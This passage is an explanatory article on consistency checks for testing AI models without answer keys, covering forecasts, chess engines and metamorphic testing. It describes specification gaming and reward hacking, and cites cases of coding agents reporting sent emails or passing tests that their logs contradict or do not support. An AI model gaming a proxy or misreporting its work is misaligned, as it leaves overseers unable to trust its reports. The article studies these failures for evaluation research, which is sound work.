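# Specification gaming and consistency checks: which failures of advanced AI show up as contradictions and which do not

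## Two ways a very capable model can be wrong

A consistency check tests an AI model without an answer key. The tester asks related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be correct. Suppose a model says there is a 70% chance that the central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it will not. The two probabilities must sum to 100%, but they sum to 120%, so at least one is wrong. The tester can know this before the meeting and without any view on monetary policy.

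Another forecaster answers 90% and 10%. These figures add up to 100% but may still be badly wrong. Suppose the evidence available beforehand supported a chance of about 60%. Then the consistent forecaster was about 30 points off on both questions, while the inconsistent one was only about 10 points off on each. A contradiction proves that there is an error somewhere, but it is a poor guide to which forecaster to trust.

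The outcome of the meeting would not show that the 90% forecast was wrong either, since an event with a 90% chance fails to happen one time in ten. Showing the error takes many forecasts with known outcomes, in which the events rated at 90% happen, for instance, only 60% of the time.

The rule about the two chances is a consistency rule, a relation that correct answers to related questions must satisfy. The ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. A locally consistent error is a wrong answer that satisfies every rule checked between it and its related answers, as the 90% forecast does. A blunder is a serious error in a single decision by a system that is otherwise very strong at the task. Only some blunders produce a contradiction.

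### Testing without an answer key

Most tests of AI models compare the model's answers with known correct ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists short mathematics problems, runnable code and puzzles with fixed constraints among the tasks whose answers a computer can easily check. Open-ended writing often has no single right answer and no automatic check, so evaluators rely on human preferences or on a model trained to imitate them.

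Human grading stops working when the model is better at the task than the graders. Anyone can see whether a chess engine won its game, but no human can reliably grade its individual moves, because the engine is the stronger player. For other tasks, the correct answer is unavailable however capable the model is. No one can check a forecast until the outcome is known, and a judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have offended while free.

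If a second model grades the first, someone still has to check the grader, and so on. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from this problem with using large language models (LLMs) as judges. If two judges disagree about which tasks a third model completed correctly, at least one of them has made a mistake, and an observer can conclude this without knowing anything about the tasks. Agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, because they may share a mistake.

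Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned the same reasoning into a general testing framework, and they acknowledge the same limit: finding no violation does not show that the model is free of errors. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) goes further, claiming that logical consistency is all anyone can establish without ground truth. That is fair when the model answers, but ground truth sometimes becomes available later, for example when the bank holds its meeting or an engineer runs the program. Outside evidence is information about correctness from any source other than the model's own answers, and how much of it a tester can get matters a great deal.

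### Satisfying the measure instead of the aim

One possible cause of a capable model making errors that are consistent with one another is the way people train and grade it. Designers can seldom score exactly what they want, so they use a proxy measure, which is a score, test or judge that comes close to it. For example, a school that wants its pupils to understand history uses their exam marks, which usually rise with understanding but are not the same thing.

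In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They give the example of a student who copies someone else's homework to get the right answers and learns nothing.

Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the exploited objective is a reward or a grade. The copied homework is an example if the teacher grades it. A landlord who must supply a smoke alarm and leaves one in a kitchen drawer has gamed a specification, but this isn't reward hacking because there is no reward. The term is most common in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and receives a numerical reward for what it does. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a household robot whose objective is to minimise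 visible clutter. The robot could score well by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cupboards.

The terminology is loose, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats specification gaming, reward gaming, reward overoptimisation and several other labels as synonyms or closely related terms. In its account, a proxy is defective whenever it ranks two possible outputs differently from the designers' real objective. If a bluffed essay earns more marks than an honest one, a pupil who works hard enough at earning marks will end up bluffing. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

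A pupil who copies homework may get every answer right, but the teacher is wrong to conclude from the marks that the pupil has learned the material. Similarly, specification gaming leads to a wrong answer when somebody uses the score to answer a different question, such as whether the job is done.

There is also reason to expect such errors to be coherent. A grader can penalize a contradiction it can see, but not a fault that never appears in what it examines, so training against the grader should remove visible contradictions first. This is a hypothesis, and neither definition guarantees it. For example, a pupil who copies homework from two friends may hand in answers that contradict each other.

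### Four things called consistency

In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research and found no agreed definition of consistency, but many narrow ones that sometimes contradict each other. Four meanings matter for judging whether a model is wrong, and a model can be consistent in any one of these senses but inconsistent in another.

The forecasting example is about whether a model's answers to related questions agree. The tester changes a question in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, then checks whether the model's answer shows that effect. For instance, the answer should reverse when the question is negated but stay the same when it is only reworded. If a model accepts that A implies B and that B implies C, it should also accept that A implies C. In a variant from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig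 (2026) have a model produce something to a specification and then judge it. They might ask it to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then answer the new question. If the model chooses another option, the tester can recognize the failure without knowing the answer to the original question.

Agreement across repeated runs is a different matter. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. When the model gives the same wrong answer every time, it has made a repeated error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use a strict version of the idea, which they call a self-consistent error. They take the model's single most favoured answer, draw 15 more with some randomness switched on, and apply the label only if the favoured answer is wrong and all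 16 mean the same thing. (Statisticians would file the steady part of a model's error under bias and the part that varies from run to run under variance.)

People easily confuse giving the same answer whenever a question is repeated with giving consistent answers to related questions. A forecaster who always gives a 70% chance of a rate cut and a 50% chance of no rate cut is perfectly repeatable but contradicts itself, because the two probabilities should sum to 100%. One that answers 90% and 10% on Monday, then 30% and 70% on Tuesday, follows that rule on both days, but its answers change widely from one day to the next.

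A tester can also look for consistency within a single transcript, the written record of one exchange. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) counts a transcript as consistent if a reader can trace the answer back to the reasoning, and states that this does not check correctness. A model fails if it argues for option B and then writes A, or if it raises a serious consideration and then ignores it in its answer. A model that reasons smoothly from a false premise to a false conclusion passes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) likewise does not count a factual error by itself as an internal contradiction. A pass also does not show that the written reasoning produced the answer. The model may have reached the answer another way and written the argument afterwards. Finding that out requires experiments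 on the model rather than a closer reading of the text.

The remaining meaning applies to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. An agent usually finishes with a report, which can be checked against the trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions and observations during one attempt at a task. In an example from *HINTBench* (2026), an agent tells the user that an email went out, but the trajectory contains evidence against the report because the email tool returned an error. In a case from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an agent reported that all tests passed. Its log merely lacks evidence for the report, since it contains only file reads and text searches and no command that would have run a test.

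The accuracy of an agent's report is separate from the quality of its work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as making a claim in the final response that contradicts evidence already available to the agent, whether the task succeeded or failed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can describe an unfinished job honestly. An agent can also misdescribe a job it has finished.

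One of their cases shows that an agent's report can match its actions and still be wrong. A user asked an agent to repair a database that lacked some of its tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. Comparing the report with the list of edits would have revealed no discrepancy, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors came back. The agent re-examined its code only after the user challenged it, and found that the code discarded every instruction it received because each one began with a comment.

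Comparing a model's report with its trajectory goes slightly beyond checking the model against itself, because the log contains a little outside evidence, such as the error message that the email tool produced. This makes the comparison stronger than the others when the log contains the relevant fact.

### What "locally" means

An error is locally consistent only relative to the questions asked and the rules applied. The forecaster who gave a 90% chance of a rate cut at the next meeting and a 10% chance of no cut passed the only rule applied. Suppose the same forecaster is then asked for the chance of at least one cut by the end of the year, well after that meeting. A cut at the next meeting would also be a cut by the end of the year, so the answer must be at least 90%. If the forecaster says 75%, the error now shows up as a contradiction, even though the original forecast hasn't changed.

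Adding questions is not always enough, because how the tester compares the answers also matters. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each voted yes or no, and a model makes three claims: Anna and Ben voted differently, Ben and Carla voted differently, and Anna and Carla voted differently. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot, because with only two ways to vote, at least two of them must have voted the same way. A tester who compares the claims only two at a time will find no contradiction.

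*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a harder case, which a row of switches can illustrate. Each claim states that one switch is in either the same position as the next or the opposite position, and a final claim states that the last switch matches the first. If the number of "opposite" claims is odd, the claims cannot all be true, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent, so a check on ninety-nine of a hundred claims would find no contradiction.

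Something similar can happen with ordinary measurements. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) considers three agents who record the length of the same beam, one in metres, one in millimetres and one in inches. Suppose the conversion between millimetres and inches uses 25 instead of 25.4. A length of 1,000 mm becomes 40 inches, and converting back with the same wrong factor returns exactly 1,000 mm, so the check on that pair passes. The other two conversions are correct and pass as well. The mistake shows up only when a length is converted through all three units and back to the first. One metre becomes 1,000 mm, then 40 inches, then 1.016 metres. This problem arises because the conversions form a loop. Heng notes that agreement between neighbours is enough when the connections between the parts contain no loops.

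Even a consistency check that covers every answer a model has given only compares those answers with each other. A forecaster may expect a rate cut, cheaper mortgages and a weaker currency, with perfectly consistent probabilities, because every figure rests on the same misreading of inflation. Inflation data or a long enough run of outcomes could reveal the mistake, but further questions to the forecaster might never do so.

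It is unclear whether advanced systems fail mostly by contradiction or mostly through errors that are consistent with one another, and which tests can catch each kind. Mancoridis and Hitzig observe that people who pick the more consistent of two models assume they give up no reliability by doing so. That assumption should be tested by experiment. If most failures are contradictions, writing more rules and asking more questions should find most of the trouble. But a model's clean record on such checks offers little reassurance if most of its errors are coherent, and the money should then go to collecting outcomes, running tests and checking proofs.

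Consistency checks detect only contradictions, so they can't be used alone to estimate what share of a model's errors are coherent. Researchers need tasks whose correct answers are known to make that estimate, but they turned to consistency checks mostly for tasks whose answers are unknown.

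## How consistency checks expose blunders without an answer key

Fluri and colleagues describe a consistency check using a relation P between questions and a relation Q between their correct answers. The consistency rule is that if a group of questions satisfies P, their correct answers must satisfy Q.

Suppose a tester separately asks a model for the chance that Argentina will win the next football World Cup and the chance that it will get through the group stage. A team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so the second chance must be at least as high as the first. If the model gives a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through, at least one answer is wrong, but the check can't show which one or whether both are.

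A violation proves a fault only if the rule has no exceptions. Fluri and colleagues therefore mostly chose rules without exceptions, accepting that they would miss some faults that a looser rule might have flagged. A single violation proves that a model is inconsistent, but for most rules it is very hard to prove that a model will never break them.

The idea comes from software engineering, where it has been called metamorphic testing since 1998. Programmers often can't tell whether a program's output is right, because working it out by hand would take too long, but they can run the program on two related inputs and compare the results. For example, a function that squares numbers must return the same result for x and −x, whatever that result is. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations of this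 kind for language tasks.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) gives a simple example of a consistency check. GPT-4o read a sentence explaining that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. It was asked which features glaciers form and had to answer "unknown" if the text didn't contain the answer. It answered "unknown", but when the testers added some stray spaces to the input, it answered "cirque". Stray spaces can't change the correct answer, so one of the two answers had to be wrong.

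### Blunders by a chess engine

Chess suits this method because the best engines play far better than any human, yet a beginner can confirm relations that follow from the rules. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The engine gives each position a value from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. They set the search to 400 nodes, so the engine examined about 400 possible positions before assigning a value.

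The researchers applied four rules. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value of the position. If the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting it can't change the value, because only pawns and castling depend on the board's orientation. If the two players swap setups, their prospects should swap too. And if the engine plays the move it recommends, the value should stay about the same, because the value is supposed to reflect best play by both sides. It may still drift slightly because the game is one move nearer its end, so the researchers did not count such small changes as failures.

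They tested three of the rules on 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. For rotations and reflections, they used pawnless boards with many pieces, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 at random. They compared each board with seven transformed versions and recorded the largest difference in value.

| Rule | Positions | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
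|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

A gap of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a certain win. Leela made errors of that size on about 180 of the random boards and, under the recommended-move rule, on about 120 positions from master games. Small gaps were far more common. The rates for rotation and reflection are not directly comparable with the others because each board had seven chances to fail.

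In one of the master-game positions, Leela recommended that Black move a rook to e8 and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the researchers played the move, Leela put the chance at 0%. If the move was the best available and 68% was right, the chance should have stayed near 68%. The rule alone isn't enough to tell what went wrong, since Black might have been losing whatever the move, in which case the 68% was the mistake. Examining the position shows that the rook move was a blunder that let White force checkmate.

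More search reduces these failures, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues raised the search limit eightfold, from 400 nodes to 3,200, the share of recommended moves with a gap above 0.05 fell by a factor of 3, from 19.5% to 6.5%. The share with a gap above 0.25 fell by a factor of about 6.6, from 0.2% to 0.03%. At that pace, halving the remaining share above 0.05 would take nearly four times as much search.

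### Was the engine superhuman?

A keen chess player objected online that the experiment didn't test a superhuman system. The player argued that with so few nodes, Leela might be no stronger than a good amateur or a grandmaster, and nobody is surprised when players at those levels blunder. On the player's computer, Leela found the winning move in one of the published failures after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds.

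The researchers replied with estimates of Leela's strength on the scale used to rate human players. A 2021 version rated about 3,000 with 100 nodes and 3,300 with 1,000, while no human has reached 2,900. They also pointed to a version of Leela that plays online without searching ahead and seems to rank in the top 0.1% of players. After a private exchange with one of the researchers, the objector conceded that Leela almost certainly plays at a superhuman level with a few hundred to 1,600 nodes, though probably not with one node.

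An engine's inconsistencies can also depend on how long it searches. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies of Stockfish, another very strong engine. One team tested it on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations from every relation they tried. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced the deviations under the original conditions, which limited the search to a depth of ten half-moves. Stockfish became much more consistent when they used deeper searches, positions from real games and other versions of the engine. For each position there was a depth beyond which the differences disappeared. They concluded that metamorphic testing was not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish.

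This suggests that many of these errors come from stopping the search too early rather than from a lasting flaw in how the engine evaluates positions. They are still errors, because an engine that returns two different values for equivalent positions is wrong about at least one of them, and anyone who relied on the wrong value would have been misled. A developer who wants to know whether to fix the engine or give it more time needs to repeat the check at several search depths.

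### Forecasts and bail decisions

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues also tested two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on forecasting. Neither was a superhuman forecaster, but their predictions, like a chess engine's evaluations, were useful for the test because nobody could grade them at the time. The researchers used a separate measure for each rule, scored violations from 0 to 1, and called anything above 0.2 a strong violation.

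| Rule | Measure of violation | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 1 (175 pairs) | Distance of the sum from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording changes nothing (104 questions, four wordings each) | Highest forecast minus lowest | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move only one way (50 questions, five years each) | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between forecasts and the correct order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
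| Bayes' rule (51 sets of four questions) | Square root of the gap between two products | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For the third rule, the model might have to predict the men's 100-metre world record in 2025, 2028 and so on up to 2040. A record time can't rise, so if the model predicts a slower time for a later year, at least one of its predictions must be wrong.

Under Bayes' rule, two ways of calculating the chance that a recession and a rate cut both happen must give the same result. One multiplies the chance of a recession by the chance of a cut given a recession. The other multiplies the chance of a cut by the chance of a recession given a cut. Suppose a model's answers give 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 one way and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 the other. The gap is 0.10, and its square root is about 0.32, so this counts as a strong violation.

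Because of the square root, any gap above 0.04 counts as a strong violation of Bayes' rule, but a forecaster who gives an event 70% and its opposite 50% scores exactly 0.2 on negation, which is just short of a strong violation. So the table doesn't show that models find Bayes' rule harder than negation. It is safer to compare the two models on the same rule. GPT-4 improved greatly on negation but hardly at all on Bayes' rule, where the difference is five sets of questions. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that complicated rules might keep exposing faults as models improve.

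The researchers also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by instructing it to work out the opposite question before answering. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the model did not become more consistent overall, because violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on rewording and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule.

The bail experiment tested a rule about fairness instead of probability: a worse criminal record should never help a defendant. The researchers took 1,560 real defendants and created ten variants of each, with somewhat heavier or lighter records and everything else unchanged. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to release each person on bail, and it answered yes, no or undecided. For 78 defendants, or 5%, its answers broke the rule. Most of these cases involved an "undecided". The answer changed from no to yes with a worse record for only three defendants,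 and from yes to no with a lighter record for seven.

Earlier studies asked whether the defendant would reoffend. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because an extra crime might, in some unusual case, lower the true chance of another, and a violation of the rule would then no longer prove a mistake. With bail, the rule rests on a moral judgement that almost everyone shares. Fluri and colleagues suspect that the failure rate is low because the cases are simple, each described by a handful of facts. A model can handle such cases with a crude formula, which will be consistent even if it is unjust.

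### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Someone choosing between two forecasters wants to know whether the more consistent one is usually more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured both consistency and accuracy, using 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 written from news articles. The questions were about events that happened after the models' training data ended but before the study, so the forecasts could be checked against known outcomes.

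They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

To compare violations of ten different rules, they converted them all into money. Imagine a forecaster who will buy or sell bets at its own probabilities. If it gives a rate cut 70% and no rate cut 50%, a trader can sell it a ticket that pays $1 in the event of a cut for 70 cents, and another that pays $1 in the event of no cut for 50 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out exactly $1, whatever the bank does. The size of this guaranteed profit is the measure of inconsistency. The actual calculation uses a market whose prices move as people trade, and for an event given probability p and its opposite given probability q the profit comes to

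−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

This formula penalizes errors near certainty more heavily. Forecasts of 50% and 60% miss the correct sum by 10 points and score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss by 10 points but score nearly six times as much.

Among the forecasters tested, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. Total violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The correlations varied widely between individual rules. They were strongest, at 0.92 and 0.71, for the rule that the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that did better on negation tended to be less accurate. *Revealed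 Rationality* (2026) summarizes the finding as consistency predicting accuracy, which is fair for the total but not for every rule.

This is partly because stronger models do better at most things, including both of these. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they tested only a limited set of forecasters. They found that the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated less strongly with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. So consistency seems to provide some extra information, though a correlation across models doesn't show that a particular inconsistent answer is less accurate than a consistent one.

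The link between consistency and accuracy weakened when researchers tried to use it to improve forecasts. They built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers until they agreed. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. Answers can be consistent without being informed. For example, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks perfectly without knowing anything about the events.

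### Repairing contradictions in newer models

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses an election example to show that a contradiction can reveal an error without showing how to correct it. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts can't both be right, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The obvious repair is to set both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the repair makes it worse.

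Their experiment, published in November 2026, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, by then a year old, on 1,587 questions with access to web search. The model's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but they missed by about 22 percentage points (the square root of the average squared error). When the questions divided the possible outcomes into three or more cases, the total missed 100% by about 47 points on the same measure. This measure gives large errors extra weight, but contradictions had clearly not disappeared.

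Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to read the related forecasts, with the reasoning and evidence behind each, and revise them. This reduced violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of numbers removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. When they withheld the reasoning from the smaller model, its improvement fell to 2.7%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the evidence rather than the consistency rules.

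Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model on forecasting questions without rewarding consistency. The model's violations on the tests of Paleka and colleagues fell by 15% overall, although violations of the negation rule rose by 46%.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), however, reports that most language models do very well on similar rules when the outcomes all belong to one event. This is probably because the model is given the outcomes together, whereas most consistency tests present each question without the others. How often a model contradicts itself therefore depends partly on how the tester presents the questions.

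Models also contradict themselves outside forecasting. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two items came earlier, for every pair in a set of 20. On one set, about 15% of the comparisons by OpenAI's o4-mini and about 4% of those by DeepSeek-R1 conflicted with the order implied by each model's answers as a whole.

Hu and colleagues gave six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the kind of chess test used on Leela. They rotated 500 pawnless positions by 180 degrees and counted a model as consistent on a pair if its values for the two versions differed by no more than three pawns. The best model was consistent on 10.6% of the pairs. Models often labeled the rotated position illegal when it was legal, so an average taken only over pairs with two ordinary scores leaves out most of the failures. For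 one model, that average would have rested on 32 of the 500 pairs.

### When a violation is a false alarm

All these figures assume that the rules applied to the questions, which is easy to guarantee for a chessboard but much harder for ordinary language. Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 tests on three language models, using 36 of the relations they had collected, and the models broke the relation in 18% of the tests. When the researchers examined more than 900 of these violations by hand, only 62% were real faults.

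The most common cause of false alarms was a bad rewrite of the question. In one test, a program that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. This changed the question, so a different answer was not evidence of inconsistency. Other false alarms arose when the software compared answers. A model might describe the relation between Charles I and Charles II as "son" once and "successor" another time, and the software counted these as a contradiction although both are correct. The rate of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task, so an overall violation rate can mean very little unless someone has checked a sample of the reported violations.

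Such checks can take little human work. Yuan and colleagues had one language model generate the related questions and another reject the faulty sets, then reviewed 50 approved sets for each of their three rules and found no mistakes. If 6% of the approved sets for a rule had been faulty, there would have been less than a 5% chance of drawing 50 good ones, so the true rate for each rule is probably below 6%.

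Randomness can also produce contradictions. To measure this, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo each question four times in identical words. The answers disagreed strongly in 6% of cases, compared with about 30% when the wording changed. Randomness therefore explained at most about a fifth of the violations.

Rerunning a failed test doesn't separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran every test that had failed, and 62% of these failed in at least six of ten runs. Of the violations caused by a badly rewritten question, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults, because the bad wording was repeated in every run.

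Some forecasts raise a different problem because they affect what happens. A widely published forecast that a bank will fail might cause the failure by prompting customers to withdraw their money. The correct answer then depends on which forecast people see, so each of two conflicting forecasts could come true if it were the one published. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't handle such cases.

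### Finding rare faults

False alarms become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose 200 of 10,000 question pairs are faulty and all 200 trigger an alarm. If a model really contradicts itself on 20% of the pairs, the tester gets about 2,000 real violations and can tolerate 200 false ones. If it contradicts itself on only 0.1%, the tester has to find about ten real violations among the 200 false ones.

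If a blunder occurs in one position out of 10,000, a tester needs to try about 30,000 random positions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Fluri and colleagues therefore tried a genetic algorithm, which searches by imitating natural selection. They began with 1,000 random pawnless boards and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when they rotated the board by 180 degrees. They kept the boards with the largest changes, swapped pieces between them, made small random alterations and repeated the process for up to 20 generations.

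With Leela set to 1,600 nodes, 0.05% of random boards produced a gap above 0.5, compared with 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3% in three runs of the genetic algorithm. Overall, the researchers counted up to nine times as many failures with the algorithm as with random sampling. The algorithm found fewer small gaps, so its benefit was in finding serious blunders. Its results show that blunders exist, but because the search is designed to find them, the results can't be used to estimate how often they occur in ordinary play.

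A tester who can see inside the model can choose test cases more precisely. Fluri and colleagues did this with a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. When they reworded one fact chosen at random, the prediction rarely changed, and then only in close cases. They then reworded the fact the model gave most weight to. Half of the predictions of "no violation" flipped, along with 7% of the predictions of "violation". The model had looked stable only because random rewording seldom changed the fact it relied on most. Outsiders usually can't run this kind of test on a commercial model because the companies don't reveal its internal workings.

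### What a clean result leaves open

Cho and colleagues used questions with known answers, so their tests also show how often a wrong answer passes the check. In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held. In about 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed, so nearly three quarters of the wrong answers passed. Some of these "wrong" answers were probably acceptable ones missing from the answer key, but the pattern was just as strong on a task with only three possible answers, where the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. This is probably because a model that gets a question wrong often gets the reworded question wrong in the same way.

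Each of these tests applied a single relation. Applying several to the same answer would catch more errors, but some sets of wrong answers satisfy every possible rule. Lin and colleagues imagine a model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre. Such a model need never contradict itself. Fluri and colleagues warn that a model could be thoroughly consistent and still unsafe in other ways, and that passing their checks "should never be interpreted as a safety guarantee".

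## Why a wrong set of answers can satisfy every rule

A tester who writes a consistency rule doesn't know the correct answers, so every possible outcome has to satisfy the rule. Paleka and colleagues include this requirement in their definition. If a rule failed whenever the central bank cut interest rates, it would flag a forecaster for correctly predicting a cut. But the requirement also means that a model can satisfy the rule by describing any possible world, however different from the real one.

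### Coherent forecasts with the wrong probabilities

Imagine a forecaster who lists every way the coming year could go and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%. The forecaster's probability for an event is the total weight of the scenarios in which it happens. With only recessions and rate cuts to consider, there are four scenarios:

| | Rate cut | No rate cut |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | 40% | 10% |
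| No recession | 20% | 30% |

The chance of a rate cut is 60% and the chance of no cut is 40%. These sum to 100% because every scenario has either a cut or no cut. A reworded question covers the same scenarios, so its answer stays the same. Bayes' rule also holds, because both ways of calculating the chance of a recession and a cut together give 40%. The first multiplies the 50% chance of a recession by the chance of a cut given a recession, which is 40/50, or 80%. The second multiplies the 60% chance of a cut by the chance of a recession given a cut, which is 40/60, or two thirds.

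Any other weights that add up to 100% would satisfy the same rules. The ten rules of Paleka and colleagues, which also cover "and", "or" and chains of conditions, all follow from adding up weights in this way.

Now suppose that in situations like this one, the bank cuts rates only 30% of the time. If the forecaster says 60% each time, the expected Brier score is

0.3 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.048 + 0.252 = 0.30.

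A forecaster who says 30% expects

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21.

In general, a forecast of p for an event with a true chance of q has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for giving the wrong probability, which here is 0.3² = 0.09. No consistency rule includes q. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, which is still better than the score of the forecaster with a detailed and coherent picture of the economy.

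The betting measure of inconsistency has the same limit. No trader can make a guaranteed profit from the coherent forecaster. But a trader who knows that the true chance of a cut is 30% can charge the forecaster 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a cut, and expect to pay out only 30 cents on average. The trader needs to know something about the bank to make this expected profit, but would not need that knowledge to exploit a contradiction.

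### A test that accepts the wrong function

Computer scientists met this problem when they tried to test programs without a second program they knew to be right. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a method in 1990, and *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains it step by step.

Suppose a program should multiply its input by 3. The correct answers satisfy f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), because 3x + 3y = 3(x + y). A tester picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the first two results add up to the third. Functions that always satisfy this rule are called linear. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that a function that satisfies it for a large share of pairs must be close to linear. Later work such as *Linear Consistency Testing* extended this result to several functions at once.

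The test doesn't show which linear function the program computes. A program that multiplies by 5 instead of 3 returns 10 for 2, 20 for 4 and 30 for 6. It passes because 10 + 20 = 30, and it would pass for every other pair too, although it is right only for an input of 0. Its error, 2x, also satisfies the rule, so adding it to the correct answers produces no violation.

The rule does catch other mistakes. *Linearity Testing* (Moshkovitz, 2016) points out that a linear function in this sense can't have a constant term. A program that computes 3x + 1 returns 7 for 2 and 13 for 4, so under the rule it should return 20 for 6, but it returns 19.

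Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld added a second test, which Warmbrand calls the neighbor test. In this example, the answer must go up by 3 whenever the input goes up by 1. The program that multiplies by 5 fails because its answers go up by 5. The program that computes 3x + 1 passes the neighbor test but fails the first one. Only 3x passes both tests on every input. The neighbor test works because the tester already knows how much the correct answers rise at each step.

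The same method can repair a program that makes scattered mistakes. Suppose a program that computes remainders is wrong on at most one input in five. To find the remainder of x, the tester splits x at random into two parts, runs the program on each and combines the results. The chance that either run is wrong is at most two in five, so most splits give the right answer. After enough splits, the most common answer is almost certainly correct. But if a program always multiplies by 5 instead of 3, splitting the input and adding the results gives the same wrong product every time.

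### Errors in the null space

In *Relational Response Fields*, Song (2026) proves a general version of this result for language models' answers. Song treats the answers as a list of numbers and each rule as a calculation that should equal a known value, usually zero.

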